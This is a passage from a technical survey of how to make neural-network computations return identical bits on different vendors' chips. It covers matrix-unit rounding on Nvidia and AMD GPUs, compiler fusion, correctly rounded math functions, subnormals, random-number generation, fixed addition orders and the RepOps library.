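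In *Generalized Methodology for Determining Numerical Features of Hardware Floating-Point Matrix Multipliers* (2025), Khattak and Mikaitis write their test inputs as formulas, so the same tests apply to any number format. They contrast this method with that of Valpey (2025), who searched all or nearly all possible inputs.

Tests of this kind detect only behaviour that someone thought to test for, so the researchers also write a software model of the unit and compare its outputs with the real chip's on random inputs. If any output differs, they work out why, correct the model and test again. Xie and colleagues tested more than a million random inputs for each instruction on nine GPUs. The outputs matched bit for bit, except for some codes for invalid results (NaNs), which no known software relies on.

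The random comparisons found behaviour that the designed tests had missed. An early version of Khattak and colleagues' MI300X model gave a different result from the chip on one FP16 input in a million. Further tests showed that the chip sometimes rounds down twice before its final rounding, once when it lines up the products' total with a larger running sum and again after adding the two. Xie and colleagues' paper describes a single rounding to 31 fractional bits at this stage. According to Khattak and colleagues, the first rounding keeps 32, and Xie and colleagues' published code already does this correctly.

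The choice of random inputs also matters. Khattak and colleagues found the mismatches by drawing exponents evenly from a chosen range, but found none when they drew every bit at random. They eventually reached 10 million inputs for each 16-bit format without a mismatch. If a model fails on a fraction $p$ of such inputs, and $N$ inputs produce no failure, then with confidence $1-\varepsilon$

$$p < \frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{N+1}$$

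approximately. For $N = 10^7$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the limit is about 1.4 in a million. That is less reassuring than it sounds. Each test input was a sum of 16 products, and one large matrix multiplication, with 10,000 tokens and 4,096 inputs and outputs per token, contains about 10 billion such sums. The limit alone would allow around 14,000 errors. The true number is probably far smaller, because the tests deliberately included extreme combinations that are rare in a real model, but only tests on full-size matrices could confirm that.

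There is some evidence of this kind for Nvidia. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) probed Ampere, Hopper and Ada Lovelace chips independently and wrote simulators that run on an ordinary processor. The simulators matched the chips on 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices, and *Hawkeye* reports that they also matched on 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. The researchers did not run a complete neural network this way.

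### Results for Nvidia and AMD

The table below combines the findings of Khattak and Mikaitis for Nvidia with those of Khattak and colleagues for AMD. Xie and colleagues did not test CDNA 1, but their findings agree on every main property for the generations they tested. "Products at once" means the number of products the hardware adds before it rounds to FP32, except in the CDNA 2 row, where the chip rounds after every addition.

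| Chip (generation) | Inputs | Products at once | Fractional bits kept when lining up products | When the running sum joins | Final rounding to FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 (Volta) | FP16 | 4 | 23 | with the products | truncate |
| Nvidia A100 (Ampere) | FP16, BF16 | 8 | 24 | with the products | truncate |
| Nvidia L40S (Ada Lovelace) | FP16, BF16 | 8 | 24 | with the products | truncate |
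| Nvidia L40S | FP8 | 16 | 13 | with the products | truncate |
| Nvidia H100, H200 (Hopper) | FP16, BF16 | 16 | 25 | with the products | truncate |
| Nvidia H100, H200 | FP8, native instruction | 32 | 13 | with the products | truncate |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | FP16, BF16 | 16 | 25 | with the products | truncate |
| Nvidia B200 | FP8, native instruction | 32 | 25 | with the products | truncate |
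| AMD MI100 (CDNA 1) | FP16, BF16 | 4 for FP16, 2 for BF16 | all | with the products | nearest |
| AMD MI210, MI250 (CDNA 2) | FP16, BF16 | groups of 4, added in pairs (2 in older BF16 instructions) | no shared window; rounds to FP32 after each addition | after each group | nearest |
| AMD MI300A, MI300X (CDNA 3) | FP16, BF16 | 8 | 24 | after the products | nearest |
| AMD MI300A, MI300X | FP8 | 16, as two alternating sets of 8 | 24 | after the products | nearest |

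None of the AMD rows matches an Nvidia row, and AMD changed its design fundamentally with each generation. The MI100 adds each small group of products exactly and rounds once, which makes it more accurate than either of its successors. Khattak and colleagues had no access to CDNA 4, the next AMD generation, whose arithmetic may differ again.

Some Nvidia generations have the same arithmetic in the 16-bit formats. The A100 and L40S form one group, and the H100, H200 and B200 form another. Two chips in the same group can return identical bits if their kernels issue the same instructions in the same order, though their standard libraries may not do this. The A100 and H100 are in different groups, which is consistent with the result in *EigenAI* that none of the outputs from those two chips matched.

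The vendors also agree in FP64, which has far more precision than neural networks need. Xie and colleagues found that Nvidia's units from Ampere onwards and AMD's in CDNA 2 and 3 process FP64 inputs as a sequence of standard fused multiply-adds. Each one rounds as IEEE 754 requires, so the results should match, apart from NaN codes, when the units use the same rounding rule. AMD's units process FP32 inputs the same way, but Nvidia's tensor cores have no full FP32 mode. The nearest equivalent, TF32, ignores the last 13 bits of each input.

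FP8 causes the largest differences. An H100 keeps 13 fractional bits, so when the largest term is 1, it drops any product smaller than 1/8,192. Xie and colleagues report that DeepSeek's developers found this lack of precision significantly reduced the accuracy of their model's training. Nvidia increased the 13 bits to 25 in Blackwell. The MI300X also uses a different FP8 encoding from Nvidia's. The bit pattern for the smallest normal E4M3 number represents $2^{-6}$ on an Nvidia chip and $2^{-7}$ on an MI300X, so software has to convert the stored values before the two chips can multiply the same numbers.

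Published descriptions of these units seem to contradict each other because they count bits differently. Xie and colleagues count only fractional bits. Several older studies add one bit for the leading 1. Khattak and Mikaitis add two, because the product of two numbers below 2 can be nearly 4. They also report a larger width for the register that holds the total, which needs room for carries. On the A100, for example, adding eight products and a running sum requires up to four extra bits.

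| Chip, 16-bit inputs | Fractional bits | With one leading bit | With two leading bits | With room for carries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 28 |
| A100 | 24 | 25 | 26 | 30 |
| H100 | 25 | 26 | 27 | 32 |

The four figures in each row describe the same hardware, but the bit count can still be wrong. Badash and colleagues describe the A100's width as 24 bits including the leading 1, but in their tests $2^{-24}$ survived next to 1, which requires 24 fractional bits. DeepSeek's developers reported 14 bits for FP8 on the H100, probably including the leading bit, and Xie and colleagues correct this to 13 fractional bits.

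### What software can change

Khattak and Mikaitis report that Nvidia's FP64 mode lets a programmer choose the rounding rule, but they list only one rule for each combination of shorter input and output formats. Khattak and colleagues conclude that software control cannot make even small matrix products reproducible across devices with different units. For BF16 inputs, a programmer cannot set an MI300X to truncate as an H100 does.

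But a programmer can sometimes choose a different instruction. Khattak and Mikaitis found two ways to multiply FP8 matrices on an H100. Nvidia's newer instruction for groups of threads uses the native FP8 unit, which keeps 13 fractional bits. An older instruction converts the inputs to FP16 and uses the FP16 unit, which keeps 25. The older instruction also splits the 32 products into two alternating sets, then adds the running sum with rounding to nearest. The same inputs on the same chip can therefore give two different answers, so recording only "FP8 on an H100" is not enough to repeat the computation.

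Software can also do some of the additions outside the matrix unit. Xie and colleagues recommend setting $c$ to zero on the MI300X and adding each block's result to the running sum in the chip's general-purpose FP32 circuits. DeepSeek's developers did something similar on Nvidia chips to improve FP8 accuracy. This removes the differences in how the units treat the running sum, but each block is still subject to the unit's own window and final rounding. The remaining options are to avoid the matrix units, to give them only numbers they can add exactly, such as small integers, or to use the published models to compute in software what the other vendor's unit would return.

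### Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend

Xie and colleagues, Khattak and colleagues, and Badash and colleagues measured no Google or Huawei chips, so their work doesn't show how many products a TPU's matrix multiply unit or an Ascend Cube adds at once, how wide its window is or how it rounds. *Mass Matrix Assembly on Tensor Cores for Implicit Particle-In-Cell Methods* (2026) notes that TPUs perform the same basic operation as the GPU units, a small matrix product added to a running sum, but with different matrix sizes and number formats. That description isn't enough to predict the exact bits of a result, since the A100, H100, MI250 and MI300X all multiply BF16 numbers and return FP32 sums, yet their results differ.

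More is public about which number formats the Ascend 910A can multiply than about how it rounds. *SGEMM-cube* (Xue, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the chip's peak speed as 256 trillion FP16 operations per second and lists no FP32 figure, because its matrix unit, the Cube, has no comparable FP32 mode. Xue, Xu and colleagues approximate FP32 matrix multiplication by splitting each number into two FP16 parts, a main part and a scaled remainder. Multiplying two split numbers produces four terms, but they omit the smallest, the product of the two remainders, which leaves three FP16 matrix multiplications.

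The method retains 22 of FP32's 24 significant bits for inputs within a limited range, and reaches 65.3 trillion operations per second. The paper reports accuracy comparable to that of an ordinary FP32 library in tests, but notes that the method does not reproduce FP32 results bit for bit, so an Ascend 910A running it could not be expected to match the FP32 mode of an MI300X.

Their error analysis assumes that the Cube adds in FP32 and rounds to nearest. That may be true, but a similar assumption would be wrong for Nvidia's tensor cores. In an earlier version of the splitting method, truncation inside those cores introduced a bias that the method could not correct, so Ootomo and Yokota had to move some additions to ordinary FP32 circuits.

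Number formats also differ. Huawei has its own four-bit format, HiFloat4, and Nvidia has NVFP4, in which each block of 16 four-bit numbers shares an FP8 scale factor. A chip that lacks a format can still use the stored values if it can convert them exactly. For example, a four-bit NVFP4 number times its block's scale factor always fits in BF16. But the native unit may add the products differently. Nvidia's unit sums each group of 16 four-bit products exactly, applies the scale factors and then aligns the groups in a window of 35 fractional bits. Converting the inputs to BF16 and using another vendor's BF16 unit would therefore not reliably give the same result.

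The probing method should also work on TPUs and Ascend processors if someone can run one matrix instruction at a time with chosen inputs. Without those measurements, an engineer who gets different outputs from an H100 and an Ascend processor cannot tell whether the matrix units or the kernels caused the difference.

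## Removing differences from compilers, math functions, tiny numbers and random draws

Much of a neural network's work happens outside the matrix units, in general-purpose circuits that follow IEEE 754 for basic arithmetic. Two vendors' chips can still return different bits there because their compilers choose different instructions, their math libraries approximate functions differently, some chips replace very small numbers with zero, and each vendor has its own random number generator. Programmers can remove all of these differences in software, but not the differences in rounding inside the matrix units.

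### Compilers and fused multiply-add

A compiler can turn $a \times b + c$ into a multiplication followed by an addition, which rounds twice, or into one fused multiply-add, which rounds once. Take $a = 1 + 2^{-12}$ in FP32 and compute $a \times a - (1 + 2^{-11})$. The exact square is

$$a^2 = 1 + 2^{-11} + 2^{-24}$$

The square of $1 + 2^{-12}$ is $1 + 2^{-11} + 2^{-24}$. FP32 numbers just above 1 are $2^{-23}$ apart, so the square lies halfway between two neighbours and rounds down to $1 + 2^{-11}$ under the tie rule. Subtracting $1 + 2^{-11}$ in a separate instruction therefore returns 0. A fused multiply-add doesn't round the square before subtracting, so it returns $2^{-24}$. Nvidia gives a similar example in its guide to floating-point arithmetic and points out that both answers comply with IEEE 754.

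According to Donaghy and colleagues, compilers fuse multiplications and additions opportunistically and make different choices for different chips. Their library, RepOps, never fuses them. On Nvidia GPUs, a programmer can prevent fusion with a compiler flag or with special multiply and add instructions that the compiler is not allowed to merge. *RepDL* (Xie, Zhang and Chen, 2025) describes a Microsoft library with the same aim as RepOps that leaves fusion on because it is faster and more accurate.

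Both conventions can work, but "always fuse" is ambiguous. In $a \times b - c \times d$, the compiler can fuse either product with the subtraction. If all four numbers equal $1 + 2^{-12}$, the result is $2^{-24}$ when it fuses the first product, $-2^{-24}$ when it fuses the second, and 0 when it fuses neither. Expressions like this occur in rotary position embedding (RoPE), which many language models use to encode a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers. Two parties who want fused operations should turn off automatic fusion and write each one explicitly in the code.

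Compilers can also rearrange formulas, for example by turning $(a+b) \times c$ into $a \times c + b \times c$. They usually do this only under "fast math" options, which trade exact IEEE 754 behaviour for speed.

In *Testing GPU Numerics*, Zahid, Laguna and Le (2024) measured how often the same program gives different results on Nvidia and AMD GPUs. They generated thousands of short random programs containing arithmetic, loops, conditions and math functions. They compiled each one for an Nvidia V100 and an AMD MI250X with the vendors' own compilers and ran both versions on the same inputs. The 652,600 runs included some of programs that AMD's conversion tool had translated from Nvidia's language. The table shows how many pairs of runs gave different results, excluding the translated programs.

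| Compiler optimization | FP32 (of 15,760 pairs) | FP64 (of 24,750 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 440 |
| Level 1 | 86 | 489 |
| Level 2 | 90 | 489 |
| Level 3 | 90 | 489 |
| Level 3 with fast math | 13,877 | 519 |

With fast math, 88% of the FP32 pairs differed. The paper reports 9% for FP32 because it averages over all five settings and counts the two runs in each pair separately. In 5,369 of the fast-math pairs, one chip returned zero and the other did not, which could happen if only one of them replaced very small numbers with zero.

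Some of the differences without fast math look like plain errors. When a program rounded $1.6 \times 10^{-125}$ up to a whole number, the AMD version correctly gave 1, but the Nvidia version gave 0 and then divided by it. In another program, the two versions gave different remainders for the same division. A remainder always has an exact floating-point answer, so at least one of them was wrong.

These counts come from 2024 compilers and older chips. Zahid and colleagues warn that random programs may not resemble real ones and that the two vendors' fast-math options probably do different things. Turning fast math off removes most of the FP32 differences, but even 45 in 15,760 would be far too many for a model that performs billions of operations per token.

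A compiler can also change the precision of a step when the code doesn't specify the change. Anthropic runs its Claude models on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault, discovered in December 2024, in which the TPU version occasionally dropped the most probable next token. The model's code computed the token probabilities in BF16, but the TPU's general-purpose circuits work in FP32. Google's XLA compiler therefore ran some steps in FP32 to save time, and the token with the highest probability differed between steps.

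BF16 numbers just above 0.5 are about 0.004 apart, so a probability of 0.501 rounds to 0.5. If one step computes a maximum probability of 0.501 in FP32 and another selects the BF16 probabilities that are at least that large, the second step selects none.

Anthropic's engineers traced the fault to an XLA option, on by default, that permits excess precision, so the compiler was working as designed. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed an earlier workaround, which exposed a separate compiler bug that sometimes returned completely wrong tokens. Anthropic says it aims for the same quality of response on every platform, which is a much looser standard than identical bits. For an exact comparison with another vendor's chip, the TPU's operators would have to turn off the excess-precision option.

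### Why accuracy limits don't fix the bits of a math function

Vendors usually publish a maximum error for each math function. Nvidia's table of errors gives two ULPs for the FP32 reciprocal square root, which matches the largest deviation Cankaya measured on Nvidia's special function units. A limit of two ULPs allows several answers for the same input, so two chips can both meet it and return different results. The limits are also not guaranteed, because they come from "extensive but not exhaustive tests", according to Nvidia documentation quoted in Intel's *CUDA vs OpenCL math builtin precision*.

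The actual bits depend on the tables and shortcuts inside the circuit. Xie and Su (2026), in *SFU-Sim*, worked these out for Nvidia's special function units from their outputs. To compute $2^x$, the unit splits $x$ into a whole number $n$ and a fraction $f$, so that $2^x = 2^n \times 2^f$. The top six bits of the fraction select one of 64 segments, each with its own three coefficients, and the other 17 bits give the position $\ell$ within the segment. The unit then evaluates a quadratic:

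$$2^f \approx c_s + b_s\,\ell + a_s\,\ell^2$$

It skips some of the low bits when it squares $\ell$, then truncates the result. Another vendor could use 128 segments, use slightly different coefficients or compute the full square of $\ell$, and get an equally accurate answer with different last bits.

Xie and Su found that one set of coefficients exactly reproduced the outputs of an A100, an RTX 4060 laptop GPU and a Blackwell workstation card on all 4.3 billion FP32 inputs to each of eight functions. These three architectures evidently share the same coefficient tables, although Cankaya describes the tables as specific to each chip architecture. Two Nvidia chips can therefore compute identical exponentials even if their matrix units differ. Xie and Su did not test Hopper chips, such as the H100, or chips from other vendors.

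The compiler also adds instructions around the special function unit. For a fast sine, they multiply the angle by $1/(2\pi)$, rounded to FP32, and truncate the product. For $2^x$ in the mode that keeps very small results, they halve any $x$ below −126 and square the answer. Other functions run in software. Cankaya found that the sines used in RoPE depend on the math library, and that different versions of a library can give different results for a fraction of inputs.

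### Avoiding approximate functions

A model can avoid some of these functions. RMSNorm needs a reciprocal square root, which a kernel can compute as a square root followed by a division, two operations whose results IEEE 754 fixes. Xie and Su compared the A100's correctly rounded square root and reciprocal with the exact answers on every FP32 input and found no errors. But according to Nvidia's table, the compiler may convert $1/\sqrt{x}$ into the approximate instruction, so the programmer has to keep the two steps apart.

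The sines and cosines in RoPE depend only on a token's position and on frequencies fixed by the model's design. The two parties could compute them once and exchange them along with the weights. A table for 10,000 positions and 64 frequencies takes about 5 megabytes in FP32. If a function's input is in BF16, it has only 65,536 possible values, so a 128-kilobyte table can replace the function completely.

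Neither trick works for softmax when the kernel computes exponentials of arbitrary FP32 numbers. The table would need 4.3 billion entries.

### Correct rounding

The most general remedy is to extend correct rounding to exponentials, sines and similar functions, so that any two libraries return identical results even if they use different algorithms.

The difficulty, called the table maker's dilemma, is knowing when an approximation is accurate enough to round. Suppose a library has to round a result to four digits and its calculation gives 1.234500, with a possible error of 0.000001. The right answer is 1.234 if the true value is 1.2344998, but 1.235 if it is 1.2345003. The library has to calculate more digits to determine which is right, and the number needed isn't known in advance.

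The precision needed to round FP32 functions correctly can be roughly estimated by treating the bits of a result beyond the 24th as random, which they nearly are. Among $2^{32}$ inputs, the result closest to a midpoint between two adjacent FP32 numbers should then be only about $2^{-32}$ of the gap between those numbers away from it. Telling the result from the midpoint takes about 24 + 32 = 56 bits, and FP64 has 53. This agrees well with the Intel study *Correctly Rounded Functions For Vector Applications*, in which Anderson, Cornea and colleagues (2026) found that most of their FP32 functions needed slightly more than FP64 precision. They could also test every FP32 input.

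Nobody can test all $2^{64}$ FP64 inputs. The first correctly rounded libraries used a method that Abraham Ziv proposed in 1991, which recalculates with increasing precision until the rounding is certain, but it could be extremely slow for some inputs. Jean-Michel Muller, Vincent Lefèvre and others later found the inputs that are hardest to round for many FP64 functions, so programmers can know in advance how much precision they need.

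Intel's FP32 code for $2^x$, for example, converts $x$ to FP64 and splits it into a multiple of 1/8 and a remainder smaller than 1/16. It looks up 2 raised to the first part in an eight-entry table and calculates 2 raised to the remainder with a polynomial. When it combines the two, it truncates the result and sets the last bit to 1 if the result is inexact. It then rounds to FP32, and the set bit ensures that a value just above the midpoint between two neighboring FP32 numbers isn't treated as the midpoint.

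Open-source libraries of correctly rounded functions include CORE-MATH, from the French computer science institute Inria, and RLIBM, from Rutgers University. RLIBM finds, for each input, the range of values that round to the right answer, then searches for a polynomial that stays inside all of these ranges. *RLIBM-PROG* (2021) reports three RLIBM-based logarithm functions in the math library of LLVM, a widely used compiler project, and *Fast Trigonometric Functions using the RLIBM Approach* (2025) extends the method to sines and cosines. The current IEEE 754 standard recommends correct rounding for many math functions, and Anderson and colleagues say the revision planned for 2029 might require it.

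The cost depends heavily on how fast a chip handles FP64. Anderson and colleagues compared their functions with ordinary versions accurate to one ULP on two Intel GPUs:

| Function | Speed on Xe-HPC, which runs FP64 as fast as FP32 | Speed on Arc B580, which runs FP64 much more slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 93% of normal | 24% of normal |
| Logarithm | 76% | 19% |
| Sine and cosine together | 81% | 20% |

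They expect versions built from 32-bit operations to do better on chips like the Arc B580. The measurements cover only the functions, so they don't show how much a whole model would slow down.

### Sharing the code instead

Two parties can also get matching results from math functions without correct rounding if they run the same code, built only from operations whose results IEEE 754 specifies exactly. The results may be slightly wrong, but the errors are the same on every chip. In the programming forum thread *Bit-reproducibilty on GPU-accelerated Fortran*, a developer named LoicReynier reported doing this with an open-source set of sines, exponentials and similar functions. With fusion disabled, the functions returned identical bits on Nvidia's V100, A100 and GH200, AMD's MI250X and several kinds of CPU. They ran three to four times slower than the standard libraries.

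Another developer in the same discussion, who was porting a weather model, reported that the functions passed tests comparing CPU and GPU results on Nvidia hardware and on machines from Sugon, a Chinese manufacturer. These are informal reports about individual functions, and the second developer didn't mention comparing the Nvidia and Sugon results. Still, they suggest the method doesn't depend on a particular vendor.

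With correct rounding, rival states don't have to run each other's code. Each can write its own library, and for FP32 functions of one input, either side can check the results for all 4.3 billion possible inputs. Shared code is easier to write, but it also requires control over the compiler, because a single fused or reordered operation can change the result.

### Numbers too small for the normal format

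The smallest positive normal FP32 number is $2^{-126}$, about $10^{-38}$. Subnormals extend the range down to $2^{-149}$, with fewer significant bits. They are slow to compute with, so some chips replace them with zero. Flush-to-zero does this to results, and denormals-are-zero does it to inputs.

Apple GPUs treat subnormal inputs as zero and replace subnormal results with zero, according to Donaghy and colleagues, while CPUs and Nvidia GPUs keep subnormals by default. If a program subtracts $2^{-126}$ from $1.5 \times 2^{-126}$ in single precision, an Nvidia GPU returns the subnormal number $2^{-127}$ and an Apple GPU returns 0.

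Differences in how chips handle subnormal numbers can break an exact comparison even when they have no practical effect. Adam, a common training algorithm, stores a running average of the square of each gradient. A gradient of $10^{-20}$ has a square of $10^{-40}$, which is subnormal, so a chip that keeps subnormal numbers stores a tiny value and a chip that replaces them with zero stores zero. The weights would probably come out the same, since Adam adds a much larger constant to the square root of this average before dividing by it. But a digital fingerprint of the full training state would not match.

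Software can't make an Apple GPU keep subnormals, so RepOps discards them on every chip. Donaghy and colleagues treat this as a general rule that machines whose results must match should all adopt the behaviour of the least capable one. Two parties whose chips all keep subnormals have no reason to discard them. They can check each chip quickly by multiplying $2^{-127}$ by 1, which gives zero if the chip discards subnormals.

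On Nvidia GPUs, a compiler flag turns on flushing for FP32. Nvidia's guide also describes a "fast mode" that combines flushing with approximate division and square roots. Turning on the whole mode to match an Apple GPU will introduce new differences, so the division and square root flags should stay at their defaults. Flushing can also have large effects. With flushing on, Nvidia's fast reciprocal treats a subnormal input as zero and returns infinity.

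BF16 has the same exponent range as FP32, so its subnormal range starts at the same point, but nonzero FP16 numbers are subnormal when their magnitude is below $2^{-14}$, or about 0.00006. If a layer's weights follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, about one in 400 is subnormal in FP16. An AMD MI250's matrix unit replaces such numbers with zero, so an H100's software would at least have to do the same before each matrix multiplication to match it.

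### Random draws

Training uses random numbers to set the initial weights, shuffle the data and apply dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero. Most language models also use random numbers to choose each token when generating text. Two chips that draw different numbers will diverge immediately, even if they round every result the same way.

Donaghy and colleagues note that a CPU, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU each produce a different random sequence from the same seed because their generators use different internal states. A single vendor's generator can also give different results when the work is divided differently. Suppose a GPU gives each parallel lane its own sequence and assigns the elements of a list to the lanes in turn. The third element gets the second number from lane 1 if there are two lanes, but the first number from lane 3 if there are four. Xie, Zhang and Chen describe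 a common fix in which each thread computes its own seed from a shared seed and its thread number. This makes runs repeatable only if the number of threads and the division of work stay the same.

A counter-based generator avoids the problem because it has no internal state. It computes the random number for position $i$ directly from the seed and the position:

$$r_i = F(\text{seed}, i)$$

Any chip can compute any $r_i$ in any order. The function $F$ usually consists of integer operations, which every chip performs exactly. To drop 10% of a layer's values, for example, a kernel can compute a 32-bit whole number $r_i$ for each value and drop the value if $r_i$ is below 429,496,730, about a tenth of $2^{32}$. The position has to include the training step, the layer and the place in the list, or the same pattern of dropped values would repeat.

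Converting these integers to other kinds of random numbers can reintroduce rounding differences. Initial weights often follow a bell curve, and one common way to generate them uses logarithms and cosines, which also need correct rounding. The seed can also vary by accident. Donaghy and colleagues derive some seeds from the names of data sources, using SHA-256 because Python's built-in hash changes each time the program starts.

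### Settings to agree on

Before comparing two vendors' chips, the parties need to agree on these points and on the conditions that make each side's own runs repeatable.

| Setting | What to fix |
|---|---|
| Fused multiply-add | Off everywhere, or written explicitly in the code wherever both sides use it |
| Other compiler options | No fast math, no reordering and no excess precision |
| Number formats | The format of every intermediate result, where each conversion happens and how it rounds |
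| Division and square root | The correctly rounded versions, with no merging into an approximate reciprocal square root |
| Exponentials, sines and similar functions | Correct rounding, or the same code built from basic IEEE 754 operations |
| RoPE sines and cosines | One shared table |
| Subnormals | Kept or replaced with zero, for both inputs and results, including the inputs to matrix units |
| Invalid results (NaNs) | One agreed code, which each side substitutes before comparing |
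| Random numbers | The generator function, the seed, the numbering of draws and the conversion to other distributions |

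## Fixing one order of additions on every chip

Two chips get the same bits if they add the same numbers in the same order and round every step the same way. The most direct way to make two vendors' outputs match is therefore to write kernels for each chip that follow one agreed order. IEEE 754 already fixes the rounding if the kernels use ordinary FP32 operations. These kernels are slower because they have to avoid the matrix units, which normally do most of the arithmetic but add in an order that no kernel can change.

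### A sum as a tree

Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, represent a sum as a dependence tree. The input numbers are the leaves, and each addition joins two earlier results. Here is the tree for adding eight numbers one after another:

```
a1   a2
  \ /
   +   a3
    \ /
     +   a4
      \ /
       +   a5
        \ /
         +   a6
          \ /
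           +   a7
            \ /
             +   a8
              \ /
               +
```

And here is the tree for adding them in pairs:

```
a1   a2   a3   a4   a5   a6   a7   a8
  \ /       \ /       \ /       \ /
   +         +         +         +
    \       /           \       /
      \   /               \   /
        +                   +
           \             /
               \     /
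                  +
```

If $a_1 = 2^{24}$ and the other seven numbers are 1, the first tree returns $2^{24}$ in FP32, because rounding removes each 1 as it is added. The second tree loses only $a_2$ and returns $2^{24}+6$. Swapping the two inputs of an addition never changes its result, so trees that differ only in that way are equivalent. Two kernels that round the same way return the same bits if their trees are equivalent for every output.

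Both trees contain seven additions, but the first takes seven steps because each addition needs the result of the one before it. The second takes three because a chip can do all the additions on one level at the same time. Adding $n$ numbers takes between $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ and $n-1$ steps, depending on the tree. An agreed order therefore doesn't have to be slow, as long as its tree allows enough additions to run in parallel.

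The tree of additions usually depends on how a GPU lays out the data. Each thread adds the numbers it holds, a group of threads combines its partial sums, and the groups then combine theirs through shared memory. Nvidia's groups have 32 threads and those of AMD's data-centre GPUs have 64, so the same source code can produce different trees on the two vendors' GPUs.

Yang and colleagues changed the compiler for Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels, so that it can build the same balanced tree of additions for any layout. On an H100 and a GB300, a newer Nvidia chip, 19 of 27 kernels ran within 10% of the speed they reach without a fixed order. The compiler can also build the same tree on AMD GPUs, using different instructions. However, the speed tests covered only Nvidia chips, and the paper does not compare outputs between the two vendors.

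### What a specification has to record

A matrix multiplication has more settings than a simple sum. Yang and colleagues collect the ones that affect the bits in a record called GEMMDesc (GEMM is the usual abbreviation for general matrix multiplication). Besides naming the instruction, it contains these fields:

| Field | What it fixes |
|---|---|
| `instruction_k` | How many products the hardware adds before it rounds |
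| `use_fast_accum` | Whether those products join the running sum in the same rounding or in a second one |
| `k_loop_step` | Which products share the first rounding when the sum's length is not a multiple of the loop's step, so that one turn of the loop is short |
| `k_cuts` and `span` | Where the kernel cuts the sum into parts, and how long each part is |
| `layout` | Whether a part takes consecutive products or every $n$th one |
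| `partial_dtype` | The number format in which the kernel stores each part's total |
| `merge_dtype` | The number format in which it adds those totals together |

For example, two parties could agree on a single addition tree for a sum of 4,096 products by splitting it into eight consecutive parts of 512 and fixing the order of additions. For each part, the kernel starts at zero and adds the products in ascending index order with FP32 fused multiply-adds. It keeps the eight totals in FP32 and adds them in order from the first part to the last.

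GEMMDesc leaves out settings that affect only speed. The height and width of an output tile determine which threads compute which entries, but each entry still has its own running sum. Fetching data further ahead, or assigning some threads only to fetch it, changes when numbers arrive but not the order in which the kernel adds them. The number of products per iteration of the main loop can also vary if the running sum carries over from one iteration to the next. Each vendor can therefore tune these settings for its own chips.

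An experiment on Nvidia GPUs supports this. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, tried 72 configurations of one kernel, combining 18 tile settings with four ways of splitting the sum, and got only four different outputs. They caution that this is the behavior of one version of Triton and that its documentation doesn't guarantee it.

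Attention needs a longer specification. The kernel reads earlier tokens in blocks and keeps track of the largest score so far, $m_j$, so that the exponentials don't overflow. When a new block raises the maximum, the kernel rescales its earlier results. With $s_t$ as the score of token $t$ and $v_t$ as its value list, the steps for block $j$ are

$$m_j = \max\left(m_{j-1},\ \max_{t} s_t\right), \qquad \alpha_j = 2^{\,m_{j-1}-m_j}$$

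$$\ell_j = \alpha_j\,\ell_{j-1} + \sum_{t} 2^{\,s_t-m_j}, \qquad O_j = \alpha_j\,O_{j-1} + \sum_{t} 2^{\,s_t-m_j}\,v_t$$

The final output is the last $O$ divided by the last $\ell$. The block size can change the result because floating-point arithmetic rounds, and 10,000 tokens need 157 rescaling steps with blocks of 64 but 79 with blocks of 128. The parties therefore have to agree on the block size, the order of the sum inside each block, the format to which the kernel rounds the exponentials before multiplying them by $v_t$, and how it handles tokens that come later in the text. They don't have to agree on the order of comparisons used to find the maximum, because finding it involves no rounding. Yang and colleagues worked this out on paper but did not build such a kernel.

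### Why the matrix units usually have to go

Yang and colleagues assume that a matrix instruction for 16-bit inputs adds its products and the running sum exactly, then rounds once. This assumption is accurate enough for comparing two kernels that use the same Nvidia instruction, because any hidden truncation affects both equally. Using it, they reproduced the outputs of Nvidia's closed-source cuBLAS library.

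Chips from different vendors can have the same `instruction_k` and still produce different bits from the same inputs. An A100 and an MI300X both add eight 16-bit products at once, so `instruction_k` would be 8 for both, but they round differently inside the instruction. Adding fields for the window width and the rounding rule would record this difference but would not remove it.

Floating-point versions of this method therefore usually run on the chip's general-purpose circuits. On the H100 that Cooper and colleagues used, those circuits peak at 51.2 trillion FP32 operations per second. Donaghy and colleagues use a peak of 1,000 trillion for the tensor cores of their H100s, about 20 times as much. The actual slowdown is often smaller, because during decode a chip spends much of its time reading weights from memory, which faster arithmetic wouldn't speed up.

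Recent AMD chips may be a partial exception because their matrix units process FP32 inputs as a chain of standard fused multiply-adds. An MI300X might be able to keep using its matrix unit while an H100 follows the same chain in its general-purpose circuits. This would require the MI300X to chain the products in the agreed order, and it would need testing on full-size matrices.

### RepOps

RepOps is the library that Arun and colleagues built for Verde, their scheme for settling disputes. For each entry of a matrix product, it computes

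$$s_0 = 0, \qquad s_k = s_{k-1} \oplus (a_{ik} \otimes b_{kj}), \qquad c_{ij} = s_K$$

where $\otimes$ is multiplication followed by rounding. Different entries can run in parallel and in any order, but the products within an entry always go in one at a time from $k=1$ to $K$. RepOps also has its own versions of exponentials, sines and similar functions.

The version in the *Verde* paper supports only FP32 and a single GPU. Arun and colleagues compared its speed with PyTorch's on several Nvidia GPUs, also in FP32:

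| GPU | Model | Extra time, inference | Extra time, training |
|---|---|---|---|
| T4 | DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | 74% | 258% |
| T4 | Llama, 1 billion | 218% | 374% |
| A100, 40 GB | DistilBERT | 84% | 312% |
| A100, 40 GB | Llama, 1 billion | 58% | 67% |
| A100, 80 GB | Llama, 8 billion | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning) |

The slowdown is largest for small matrices because they have too few entries to keep the chip busy. Multiplying matrices of size 256 took about three times as long as in PyTorch. For large matrices, the paper's introduction gives an overhead below 30%, a later section gives 30–60%, and the results section gives about 35% on the T4 and 60–70% on the RTX 3090. The results section's figures are probably the most reliable, since they are for specific GPUs.

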